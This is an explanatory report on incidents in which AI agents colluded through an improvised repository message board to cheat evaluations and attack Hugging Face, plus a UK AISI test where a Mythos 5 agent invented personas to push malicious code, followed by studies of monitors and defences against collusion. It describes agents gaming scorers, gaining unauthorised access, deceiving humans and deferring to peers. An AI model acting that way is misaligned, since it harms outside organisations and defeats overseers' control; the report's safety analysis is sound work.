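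The transcripts did not record when each action took place, so METR estimated the times from moments when an agent saw a clock. It tested the method by hiding 139,000 known times and estimating them from the others. Half the estimates were within about 12 seconds of the true time, and 99.8% were within five minutes. However, the known times cluster, and where they are sparse an estimate can be hours off. Such an error could reverse the apparent order of two events and make it look as if the wrong agent had influenced the other.

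Most transcripts were too long for a person to read, often millions of tokens. METR had GPT-5.6 Sol search them for 12 kinds of behaviour, such as helping peers or deceiving humans, and rate the importance of each example. Other agents running on the same model then investigated the examples and wrote reports. The analysis used about $400,000 of free credit from OpenAI and filled well over a thousand pages. Three people could check only a little of it.

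The AI analysts made serious mistakes. One overlooked a large amount of data, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. The results also depended on how strictly a classifier applied its instructions. A strict search found that 20% of agents were interested in tampering with their transcripts, while earlier, looser searches had found about 50%.

GPT-5.6 Sol was also one of the two models that had taken part in the attack, and as an analyst it often adopted the viewpoint of the agent it was reading about. In one case, an agent used stolen credentials to submit malicious code to Hugging Face under a harmless description. The analyst did not make clear that this was deceptive. METR asked a second analyst to review the case, and the second analyst suggested that the first had overstated the problem because the other agents on the message board had approved the submission.

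METR did not catch the model lying but is not confident that it would have noticed a lie. Anderson recommends that monitors be different models from the agents they watch, ideally from a different family. Having another company's model repeat some of the searches would have been a useful check.

These weaknesses affect some findings more than others. Anyone who reads the messages can see that the agents coordinated. The finding that agents rarely tried to deceive humans is less certain, because it depends on searches that found few examples and may have missed others. METR does not report planting known examples to measure how many the searches would miss.

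### What OpenAI redacted or excluded

OpenAI did not pay METR, apart from the free credit, but it could remove non-public information from the report. It allowed 30 direct quotations from the agents' reasoning, so METR paraphrased the others. OpenAI also removed details about the agents' budgets, some technical failures and the training of the research model. METR says OpenAI removed nothing else important to the report's conclusions, except where the report notes otherwise. METR also admits that it did not want to discourage companies from inviting outside investigators, and that this affected some of its drafting and redaction decisions.

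The agreement covered June 26 to July 13, and nearly all the transcripts date from July 7 or later. It excluded the agents' earlier message boards, their later break-in to OpenAI's own systems and the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards. It also excluded how the behaviour arose in training, which is a serious gap because some of the main explanations depend on what the models had learned.

### OpenAI's own account

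OpenAI's report covers some of this missing history. On May 12, an agent in a training run needed a file it couldn't reach, so it left a note in the repository asking others to upload the file. Other agents found notes like this the next day and began leaving their own. Around May 26, an internal team noticed agents using the repository as a message board and gaining internet access they were not supposed to have.

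On June 27, a security alert led OpenAI's responders to an ExploitGym run that was using the repository as a message board. The on-call staff let the run continue. On July 4, the agents' activity made the repository unavailable, and OpenAI found that they had gained administrator access. The company switched to a rebuilt repository, which wiped the old messages, and resumed the tests on July 7. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concludes that OpenAI missed several warnings and failed to act on them.

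According to Anderson, OpenAI had deliberately disabled monitoring systems for these tests and used models that refused fewer hacking tasks. OpenAI says more specifically that it had switched off the filters its products use to block dangerous hacking requests, to measure the most its models could do. It did monitor some models' written reasoning, but mainly when staff used them for coding. Ordinary security monitoring was running and raised the alarms on June 27 and July 5. The failure was therefore partly one of judgement. People had seen the message board, but the leaders responsible for incident response had not understood what it meant.

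The two reports differ on what the agents were looking for. OpenAI writes that they were looking for solutions to their tasks, while METR concludes that most were looking for information about the scorer. Both aims were common, and METR found them hard to tell apart. The difference matters for test design because hiding the solutions better would not have stopped agents that were looking for information about the scorer.

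OpenAI describes the incident as an outlier that required a rare combination of impossible tasks, persistent models and messages from peers. The attack was unusually large, but the models' coordination was not unusual, since OpenAI's own researchers told METR that the models had tended to improvise message boards since at least May.

### Competing explanations

The simplest explanation is reward seeking, meaning that the agents did whatever seemed likely to get them a passing score. This explains their preoccupation with the scorer. OpenAI also found that training had sometimes rewarded its models for cheating, and that cheating became more common during the training runs behind this incident. Reward seeking does not easily explain why agents risked their own tasks for the group, although many of them believed they could no longer pass.

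Another explanation is that impossible tasks drove the agents to cheat. In OpenAI's tests, no model had ever solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks. These made up 22% of the tasks in the test but 93% of the tasks discussed on the board. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to come up as any other:

(0.93 / 198) / (0.07 / 700) ≈ 47

This is strong evidence that difficulty led agents to the board. Part of the effect may come from time, because agents work longer on hard tasks, and OpenAI found that agents with more room to reason were more likely to take part. It is also unclear how many of the tasks were impossible. ExploitGym estimates that 30 to 40% were, but models had produced correct answers to 78%. Either the estimate is too high or some of those answers came from using a different flaw or from cheating. An impossible task would explain why an agent looked for a way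 out, but not why it attacked a company instead of reporting that the task was broken.

The agents may also have learned to defer to other agents, though this is a conjecture. OpenAI trains its models to work together through an official tool, and believes they extended this habit to unapproved channels. In one training run behind the research model, the overall rate of unauthorised communication stayed about the same, but serious cases, such as agents sharing data they should not have, rose sharply. One agent that was considering a risky experiment wrote, "We should obey collective."

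Finally, agents may have joined because they saw others doing so, much as agents in Vaid's experiments copied their teammates' cheats. Only 21 of the 100 agents mentioned helping peers, but an agent can follow others without giving that as a reason. Anderson points out that most agents were probably trying to cheat before they found the board. Their peers may have given them an excuse for what they were already trying to do.

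These explanations are compatible. Impossible tasks may have prompted agents to look for a way to cheat, which led them to the board, where their peers drew them into the attack. To measure how much each factor contributed, researchers could recreate the situation in a sealed environment, with an imitation company as the target, and change one factor at a time.

| Explanation | What to change | Result that would support it |
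|---|---|---|
| Reward seeking | Train two copies of a model, one of which never earns a reward for cheating | The copy without those rewards attacks less |
| Impossible tasks | Assign solvable and impossible tasks at random, with equal budgets | Agents with solvable tasks rarely join |
| Trained deference | Compare two copies that differ only in their training to collaborate | The copy without that training ignores more assignments |
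| Peer influence | Keep the technical information on the board but remove signs that others are attacking | Fewer agents join |

The factors could also reinforce one another. For example, training to collaborate might matter only when an agent is stuck. Testing every combination of four factors takes 2⁴ = 16 conditions, each with many separate groups, which would be expensive if a group needs hundreds of agents. Small groups may behave differently, and agents rarely shared solutions in the small simulation by Rose and colleagues. OpenAI has also deactivated the research model and locked it away, so outsiders can't repeat the test with the agents that led the attack.

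OpenAI has published one relevant experiment. In preliminary tests, models' tendency to compromise infrastructure during ExploitGym could fall more than a hundredfold when they had the software and instructions that OpenAI uses in its products. The behaviour therefore depends heavily on the set-up. However, OpenAI changed the software and instructions together, so the tests do not separate their effects, and the result does not favour any of the four explanations.

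### The Mythos 5 incident

A smaller incident in the same month mostly involved another company's model. The UK AI Security Institute's *Incident Report* describes a hacking test that the institute ran 122 times with seven models. In 10 of the runs, agents went beyond the test and took a total of 19 actions targeting real people or organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run.

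In the most serious case, an agent running on Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into a public open-source project. It invented several people and used them to press the project's maintainer to approve the code, but a human maintainer refused. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

These agents reached the internet without breaking out of their test environment, because AISI had given them access. AISI had also switched off the developers' filters against hacking. It had no system for monitoring the test as it ran, so the behaviour continued from July 25 to July 28, when general security monitoring detected unusual data transfers. AISI then stopped every run within about an hour, whereas OpenAI had let its agents continue after the alert in June.

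To coordinate across runs, one agent left public messages offering to collaborate, along with instructions for reusing its accounts. Most of the 19 actions came from a single sustained effort by one agent, so they are weaker evidence of how often Mythos 5 behaves this way than 17 unrelated actions would be.

The incident helps narrow down the explanations. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions led the agent to believe that no permitted solution existed. In others, the agent broke the rules even though it had everything it needed to solve the task properly, so this kind of behaviour does not require an impossible task. It also does not require training specific to OpenAI, since most of the actions came from an Anthropic model.

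AISI had not told the agent to avoid deceiving people, and it does not know when the agent realised that its actions affected the real world. The agent may have committed some of the misconduct because it thought everything around it was part of the exercise. This excuse is less plausible for the agents that attacked Hugging Face, because many of them wrote that the attack was outside their task.

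### Four lessons, and how well the evidence supports them

Anderson's analysis for the Cooperative AI Foundation draws four lessons from these incidents and the GTG-1002 espionage campaign. It came out on the same day as METR's report and does not use METR's findings, which support some of the lessons better than others.

**Safe agents can form an unsafe group.** METR gives good evidence that the group could do things its members could not do alone. It is less clear that the group made its members unsafe, because most of them were already trying to cheat when they found the board. The board did at least redirect them, as the share of agents on it that were attacking Hugging Face rose from about 20% to over 90% within hours of a technical breakthrough.

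**Copies of a model can start behaving harmfully together.** The attack is a clear example, since hundreds of agents joined within a day and the great majority ran on one model. Anderson warns that many agents could suddenly start behaving harmfully even if none had a hidden long-term goal, so a developer can't rule out this danger by showing that its models have no such goals. The idea that something in shared code could trigger such a change is still conjecture.

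**Groups of rogue agents tend towards more ambitious goals.** This is also mostly conjecture. Anderson argues that agents with ambitious goals need more help, that such goals spread more readily within a group, and that attempts to shut groups down leave the most persistent ones. The first message on the board did come from an agent that was stuck. But although the agents' methods became far more ambitious during the attack, their goal hardly changed, and most were still only trying to pass the test.

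The message board returned after OpenAI wiped it, and Anderson also cites this as a sign that persistent groups survive. But OpenAI reports that it trained the research model while the earlier board existed, so the new agents may have learned in training to use the repository as a message board. This explanation is simpler, because the habit would have survived in the model's weights without any group surviving the wipe.

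**Preventing collusion can conflict with preventing other failures.** The Hugging Face attack fits Anderson's prediction that training agents to cooperate makes collusion more likely, since OpenAI had trained the research model for persistence and collaboration. An agent that ignored messages from unknown senders would have been safer on that message board, but it might also miss important information from other agents. Nobody has yet measured how much useful cooperation a developer would have to give up to prevent an attack like this.

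## Preventing and stopping malicious collective behaviour

OpenAI's agents needed to install software from a shared repository, but they didn't need to leave one another messages there. If each agent had used its own copy, the message board behind the Hugging Face attack could not have formed in the repository. Safeguards like this are often easy to set up, and they work even if nobody recognises bad behaviour. Safeguards applied while agents are running depend more on noticing that something is wrong, and those applied after an alarm can also harm honest agents.

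### Before a run

A designer can list which agents need each other's work and give the rest no shared place to write. Clearing a shared place is not enough. When OpenAI wiped a message board, new agents rebuilt it.

Blocking private channels more than halved the share of users defrauded in the simulated social network described earlier, but colluders can also coordinate in public. Tao and colleagues put two malicious agents in groups of five, all running on DeepSeek-V3.1, and gave them no private channel. When the two worked together, they misled the group on 43 to 46% of questions, compared with 28 to 32% when they acted independently.

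Reducing the links between agents may not help much either. Tao and colleagues report that collusive attacks succeeded in up to 57% of cases in a fully connected network and in more than 43% in star and layered networks. But in their main results for the same model, attacks on the fully connected network succeeded in only 43 to 46% of cases, so the difference between network types could be noise.

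The designer must also control who can join. A classic result about distributed systems guarantees that honest members can reach agreement if

f < n/3

where f is the number of malicious members and n the size of the group. A group of seven can therefore tolerate two malicious members. If one of them creates a helper, the group has three among eight and the guarantee no longer holds. Yang and colleagues therefore argue that a claim about how many bad members a system can tolerate is incomplete unless it states who counts as a member.

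Limits on authority matter because agents pass on permissions along with work. In one of Anthropic's cases, a subagent treated its supervisor's instruction as permission to edit a job that a person had told both agents to leave alone. A check outside the models could have blocked the edit. Yang and colleagues describe proposals such as Agentic JWT, which ties each permission to what the user originally wanted. Such checks work only if every handover passes through them, and withdrawing a permission later does not undo what agents have already done with it.

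Finally, someone should check that the tasks can be solved, for example by testing a known solution to each one. Nearly all the tasks that OpenAI's agents discussed on their message board were tasks no model had solved. Checking takes skilled labour, and the hardest tasks may have no known solution. If a task has not been checked, its instructions can say that "I could not solve this" is an acceptable answer and name a person to tell. These measures would not prevent every incident, because agents in the UK AI Security Institute's tests sometimes broke the rules on solvable tasks.

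### During a run

Agents in Vaid's experiments often copied cheats that the shared record had labelled as rejected. It would be safer to hold each submission back until it passes review, so that other agents never see the rejected ones, but Vaid did not test this. Waiting for review would slow the group down, and agents could no longer learn from one another's honest failures unless the reviewer described what had gone wrong.

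Warnings from honest agents also reduced cheating in those experiments, but had much less effect once the system had accepted a cheat, so they should also reach someone who can reverse the acceptance. A tool for reporting to a human is easy to build, though the agents that attacked Hugging Face seem to have lacked one. Someone has to check the reports, because agents could use false ones against competitors.

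Monitors can catch what agents do not report. Anderson advises using a monitor from a different model family than the agents, but there is little experimental evidence that this works better. Yang, Ding and colleagues tested two outside judges for spotting malicious models: one running on the same base model as the group, and a reward model (a model trained to score answers) from another family. They worked about equally well, although the reward model had an unfair advantage because one kind of malicious model had been trained to get low scores from it. Both judges scored short answers, which is much easier than following a long plot between copies of the judge's own model.

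Monitoring everything takes a lot of computing. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* reports that OpenAI now monitors all training and evaluations in which models at the level of GPT-5.6 Sol or above can use tools. The system reads the models' written reasoning, and classifiers check their internal states. Anything suspicious goes to an automated investigator, which can alert staff. OpenAI estimates that the monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computing as running the monitored models.

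### Written bans and enforced penalties

Forbidding collusion takes almost no effort, but Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026), in *Institutional AI*, found that a written ban alone did little to prevent it. In their simulated market, two agents sold the same two products. Each agent decided how much of each product to make, and prices fell as total output rose. The agents could see each other's past output but could not exchange messages. They could still collude by dividing the market so that each took one product and left the other to its competitor.

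Some specialisation is normal, because each firm may be better at making one of the products. In the earlier study whose market they copied, a firm paid 40 per unit for one product and 50 for the other, its competitor had the opposite costs, and the price was 100 − Q/2 for a total output of Q. If the firms competed, each would make about 47 units of its cheaper product and 27 of the other. Each product's market would then be split 64% to 36%. A common measure of concentration adds up the squares of the market shares:

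concentration = 0.64² + 0.36² ≈ 0.54

Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues called collusion severe if concentration was more than 80% above the competitive level, if a firm's specialisation was more than 150% above the competitive level, or if both exceeded somewhat lower limits. If one firm took the whole market for a product, concentration would be 1, which is 86% above the competitive level.

They ran each condition 90 times, using GPT-5 Mini, Grok-4 Fast and Gemini 2.5 Flash in six pairings.

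| Condition | Severe collusion | Strong or severe collusion | Average total profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| No rule | 50% | 71% | 79,829 |
| Written ban | 44% | 69% | 76,711 |
| Enforced penalties | 6% | 24% | 66,815 |

The six-point difference between the ban and no rule could easily be due to chance (95% confidence interval about −9 to 20 points). The ban's effect also varied by model. With the ban, average collusion (on a scale from 0 to 4) fell from 3.2 to 2.4 between two copies of Grok but rose from 2.9 to 3.6 between two copies of GPT-5 Mini.

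In the third condition, a simple program looked for signs of collusion in the public market data. It first warned a firm that showed them, then fined it 35%, 75% or 100% of its profit for the round, with a minimum fine of $200. As a last resort, it suspended the firm from the market for several rounds. Firms whose behaviour improved could earn credits that reduced their fines. In every round, the agents read a notice about their status and how to recover.

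According to the paper, penalties should deter a selfish agent if

p · S ≥ Δπ

where p is the chance that collusion leads to a penalty, S is the expected loss from the penalty, and Δπ is the extra profit from colluding for one round. If collusion earns an extra $300 and leads to a penalty half the time, the penalty must cost at least $600. This is too low if agents can collude for several rounds first. After five rounds they would have gained $1,500, so the penalty would have to cost $3,000. In the experiment, the first sanction took effect around the fifth round on average.

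Severe collusion fell sharply, from 50% to 6%, and average collusion fell in all six pairings. But the agents did not always obey once they knew about the penalties. The program issued 427 fines and took action in 81 of the 90 runs. Part of the effect may come from the notices, which gave agents more information than the ban did. Testing this would require sending the notices without collecting any fines. The program also penalised much the same patterns that the study counted as collusion, so the agents may have learned to avoid those patterns without competing harder in other ways. Profits fell by 16%, but part of that fall was due to fines, so it does not show how much customers would gain.

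Written instructions sometimes work better than this. In the experiments on self-spreading ideas, a short warning made agents almost immune to the ideas. However, those agents lost nothing by obeying, whereas an agent that obeyed the ban in the market gave up profit.

### After an alarm

An operator who suspects an agent can cut its links, remove it or try to repair it.

After each round, G-Safeguard deletes every outgoing link of the agents it has flagged, so they can still receive messages but not send them. Wang and colleagues tested it on networks of 20 to 80 agents. In every network, at most 12% of agents misbehaved after three rounds with G-Safeguard, compared with at least 23% without it. Cutting links stops further spread but does not correct agents that the attacker has already reached. In one test with a manipulated tool, half of the Llama agents in a chain misbehaved from the start.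 Three rounds later, the share was 70% without G-Safeguard and 61% with it.

GroupGuard acts more slowly but more harshly, first giving suspected agents test tasks and then permanently cutting the outgoing links of those that fail. In one attack, agents kept endorsing one another and misled groups on 46% of questions. With DeepSeek-V3.1, GroupGuard brought average accuracy back to 94.2% after this attack.

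That recovery is surprisingly good for a detector that makes many mistakes. In one test, GroupGuard flagged about 16% of honest agents. If its mistakes were independent, it would wrongly silence at least one of three honest agents in 41% of groups (1 − 0.84³). Silencing honest agents probably did little harm because all the agents answered the same question, so any remaining honest agent could supply the answer.

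Yang, Ding and colleagues excluded suspect models before the group began working together. Using outside judges recovered about 4.5 percentage points more of the original performance than unsupervised methods did. One unsupervised method made a router choose at random between its two top-ranked models. On a programming test, the router scored 89% without a malicious model and 84% with one. Random choice lowered its score to 72%, perhaps because the router often skipped the best model.

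### Repairing an agent

Removing an agent does more damage when each agent has its own job. Xu and colleagues tested this with research questions that needed five specialist agents, including one that retrieved documents and one that wrote the final answer. When G-Safeguard cut off agents it suspected, the share of runs that produced any final answer fell from 96% to 68%.

Their own system, AcMAS, keeps the agent and changes its internal activations. If the distance δ between an agent's activations h and the normal average μ exceeds 0.12, AcMAS raises an alarm and generates the response again with corrected activations:

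corrected h = h + λ(μ − h)

λ = (δ − 0.12) / (0.35 − 0.12), but never more than 1

An agent with δ = 0.20 has λ = 0.35, so AcMAS moves its activations about a third of the way to the average. At δ = 0.35 or more, AcMAS replaces the activations with the average. That average contains no information about the current question, so it is unclear how an agent can still give a specific answer after its activations are fully replaced.

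The table shows the share of correct answers.

| Task | No attack | Attack, no defence | G-Safeguard | AcMAS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common-sense questions | 98.9% | 16.1% | 78.9% | 98.6% |
| School maths | 82.8% | 9.0% | 63.9% | 81.3% |
| Research questions for specialists | 62.1% | 4.4% | 35.5% | 61.9% |

AcMAS also has the better detector, so this comparison does not isolate the benefit of repair. Xu and colleagues therefore kept the AcMAS detector but isolated agents instead of repairing them. The share of research runs that produced an answer fell from 98% to 68%, and the share of attacks that succeeded rose from 5% to 15%. The 68% and 15% are identical to G-Safeguard's results, although the detectors are very different, so somebody should repeat the test.

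In one of their examples, three agents have to name the country where the author of *The Lord of the Rings* was born. The first identifies Tolkien, the second looks up his birthplace, and the third names the country. An attacker has planted a false note in the second agent's memory saying that Tolkien was born in England. If the operator removes the second agent, the third never receives a birthplace. After a repair, the second agent answers "Bloemfontein" and the third correctly concludes "South Africa".

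The model probably knew Tolkien's birthplace from its training, but if the planted note had contained false bank details for a supplier, no change to the activations could have supplied the correct ones. The false note also seems to stay in memory, where another agent might read it. Repair adds about 12% to the time a response takes, and it is unclear how much repair harms an honest agent after a false alarm.

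### When is it worth removing a suspect?

The results for the research questions can serve as a rough example. Suppose that a group scores 62.1% if the suspect is honest and stays, 4.4% if it is malicious and stays, and 35.5% if the operator removes it. If q is the chance that the alarm is right, the expected scores are

leave the suspect: 62.1(1 − q) + 4.4q

remove the suspect: 35.5

Removal is better once q exceeds (62.1 − 35.5) / (62.1 − 4.4), or 46%. In the earlier example of a company's detector, only 31% of alarms were right. At that value of q, leaving the suspect in place gives an expected score of 44.2%, so removing it would lower the score by almost nine points. For the common-sense questions, the threshold is 24%, so removal would be worthwhile even at 31%.

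This is only an illustration, because the 35.5% comes from runs in which G-Safeguard sometimes flagged the wrong agents. The illustration also assumes that a wrong answer is the worst possible outcome. If the suspected agent can make payments or attack another company, the operator should act on a much weaker suspicion.

The operator can also take milder steps, such as holding back the suspect's payments while someone checks it, or giving its job to a fresh agent. The fresh agent keeps the role filled but may not end collusion. In Cahyono's experiments, the remaining colluder often recruited the newcomer while colluding was still rewarded, so it is safer to replace or reset the whole suspected coalition.

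### A framework for judging a defence

Yang and colleagues propose describing every defence in five parts. The table applies these parts to the small firm introduced at the beginning, where one agent reads emails, one drafts requests and one makes payments. All three share a notes file, and an attacker has emailed the firm false bank details.

| Part | What the designer must state | Answer for the firm |
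|---|---|---|
| Path target | Which attack path the defence has to break | False details travel from an email to a payment |
| Observation | What the defence can see | All messages and every change to the notes file |
| Intervention | What it can change, and when | It can hold a payment before the money leaves |
| Trust boundary | What must remain trustworthy | The payment check and the log of who wrote each note |
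| Recovery | What it can repair if prevention fails | It can find every copy of the details, correct them and try to recall payments |

The framework makes gaps easier to see. A filter on messages from the reader to the drafter might do very well in a test, but false details could still reach the payer through the notes file. If the filter stops 99% of attacks through messages, but nothing checks the file and half of the attacks through it succeed, an attacker who tries both routes succeeds in about 50.5% of cases (1 − 0.99 × 0.5). Checking the bank details just before payment would cover both routes.

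Most defences control one step, such as who may join, how agents vote or which messages get through. Blocking that step does not protect the system if harmful influence can lead to the same result another way. Yang and colleagues call this problem path closure and consider it one of the two weakest points of existing defences. A defence also can't respond to steps it doesn't detect.

Recovery is the other weak point, and studies measure it less directly than prevention and containment. By the time an operator isolates an agent, others may have copied its claims into memory, used its permissions or created new agents that inherited both. Somebody has to find all these traces, withdraw the permissions, repair the files and then test whether the system is safe again. G-Safeguard and GroupGuard do none of this. Even repairing every file will not remove behaviour stored in the model's weights.

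### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI describes its new safeguards in *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026). It had paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from September 20 to October 1, after a research model gained limited internet access. Frontier training now runs without live internet access, and OpenAI's strongest models continually test whether the barriers hold. A central system can stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. OpenAI also introduced safety cases, which are structured, evidence-backed arguments that a system is safe enough. A model must pass one review before it moves from research to use by staff, and another before release.

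Cutting off the agents' internet access would have blocked the route to Hugging Face, but not the message board, which was inside OpenAI's network. Agents later broke into OpenAI's systems too. This safeguard therefore protects outsiders better than it protects OpenAI.

The 35-second limit is short compared with an attack that lasted for days, but an agent can still do a lot in that time. The agents that flooded a queue in Anthropic's experiment each sent 30 requests per second, so each could have sent about 1,000 more in 35 seconds. A quick switch also helps only if somebody uses it, and in June OpenAI's staff let a run continue after an alert. The company therefore needs to decide in advance which alarms justify a halt, and the safety cases would be a good place to record them.

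### Who can act

OpenAI could order a halt because it ran every agent involved. Reid and colleagues, in their August 2026 report for the Australian government, point out that this power disappears as agents from other organisations join. For each risk, they ask who can act.

- Under singular governance, the one organisation in charge can change or stop any agent.
- Under federated governance, where several organisations agree on rules, a company can stop its own agent but depends on the others, or on the operator of the shared environment, to deal with theirs.
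- In an open environment, a company can restrict what its own agent does, but other protections depend on public infrastructure and collective action.

The report advises companies to work out which case applies before they choose safeguards, and to consider not deploying the system. This advice is useful because many of the safeguards above assume singular governance. AcMAS needs the internal activations of every agent it protects, and G-Safeguard needs every agent's messages. The fines in the simulated market worked because one program could take money from both firms, but on the open internet a company could not fine an agent run by someone else.

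Reid and colleagues identify gaps that neither companies nor voluntary agreements can close, though they make no policy recommendations. One gap is the lack of common standards for identifying agents. Without them, an agent that one marketplace has banned could return under another name.

### Do restrictions destroy useful cooperation?

Agents work in groups because sharing information helps them, but most of these safeguards make sharing harder. In Anthropic's bug-hunting test, agents that shared a forum found far more flaws than agents working separately, although they also used more compute. In the hidden-profile task, each agent knew something the others didn't, so the group could not have combined these facts without communicating.

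Many restrictions block only contact that the task does not require. The agents taking ExploitGym had separate tests to solve, so OpenAI could have kept them apart without losing any legitimate teamwork. Restrictions can even improve cooperation. When Paliskara and colleagues stopped agents from placing a group order before reading their messages, the agents got more orders right.

Designers can also restrict what agents do with information instead of restricting the information itself. Sellers in the simulated market could watch each other throughout, and the program stepped in only when their output looked collusive. This is harder than removing a channel because someone has to define collusive output. A firm that specialises for good reasons may also be fined.

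These replies do not help when the same channel carries both the useful work and the harmful plans. A designer then has to measure how much useful work the restriction blocks. Suppose that 100 groups with a shared forum finish 80 jobs and break a rule in 10 runs, while 100 groups without it finish 74 jobs and break a rule in 2. Removing the forum prevents eight violations but leaves six more jobs unfinished. That is well worth doing if the violations are attacks on other companies, but not if they are untidy files.
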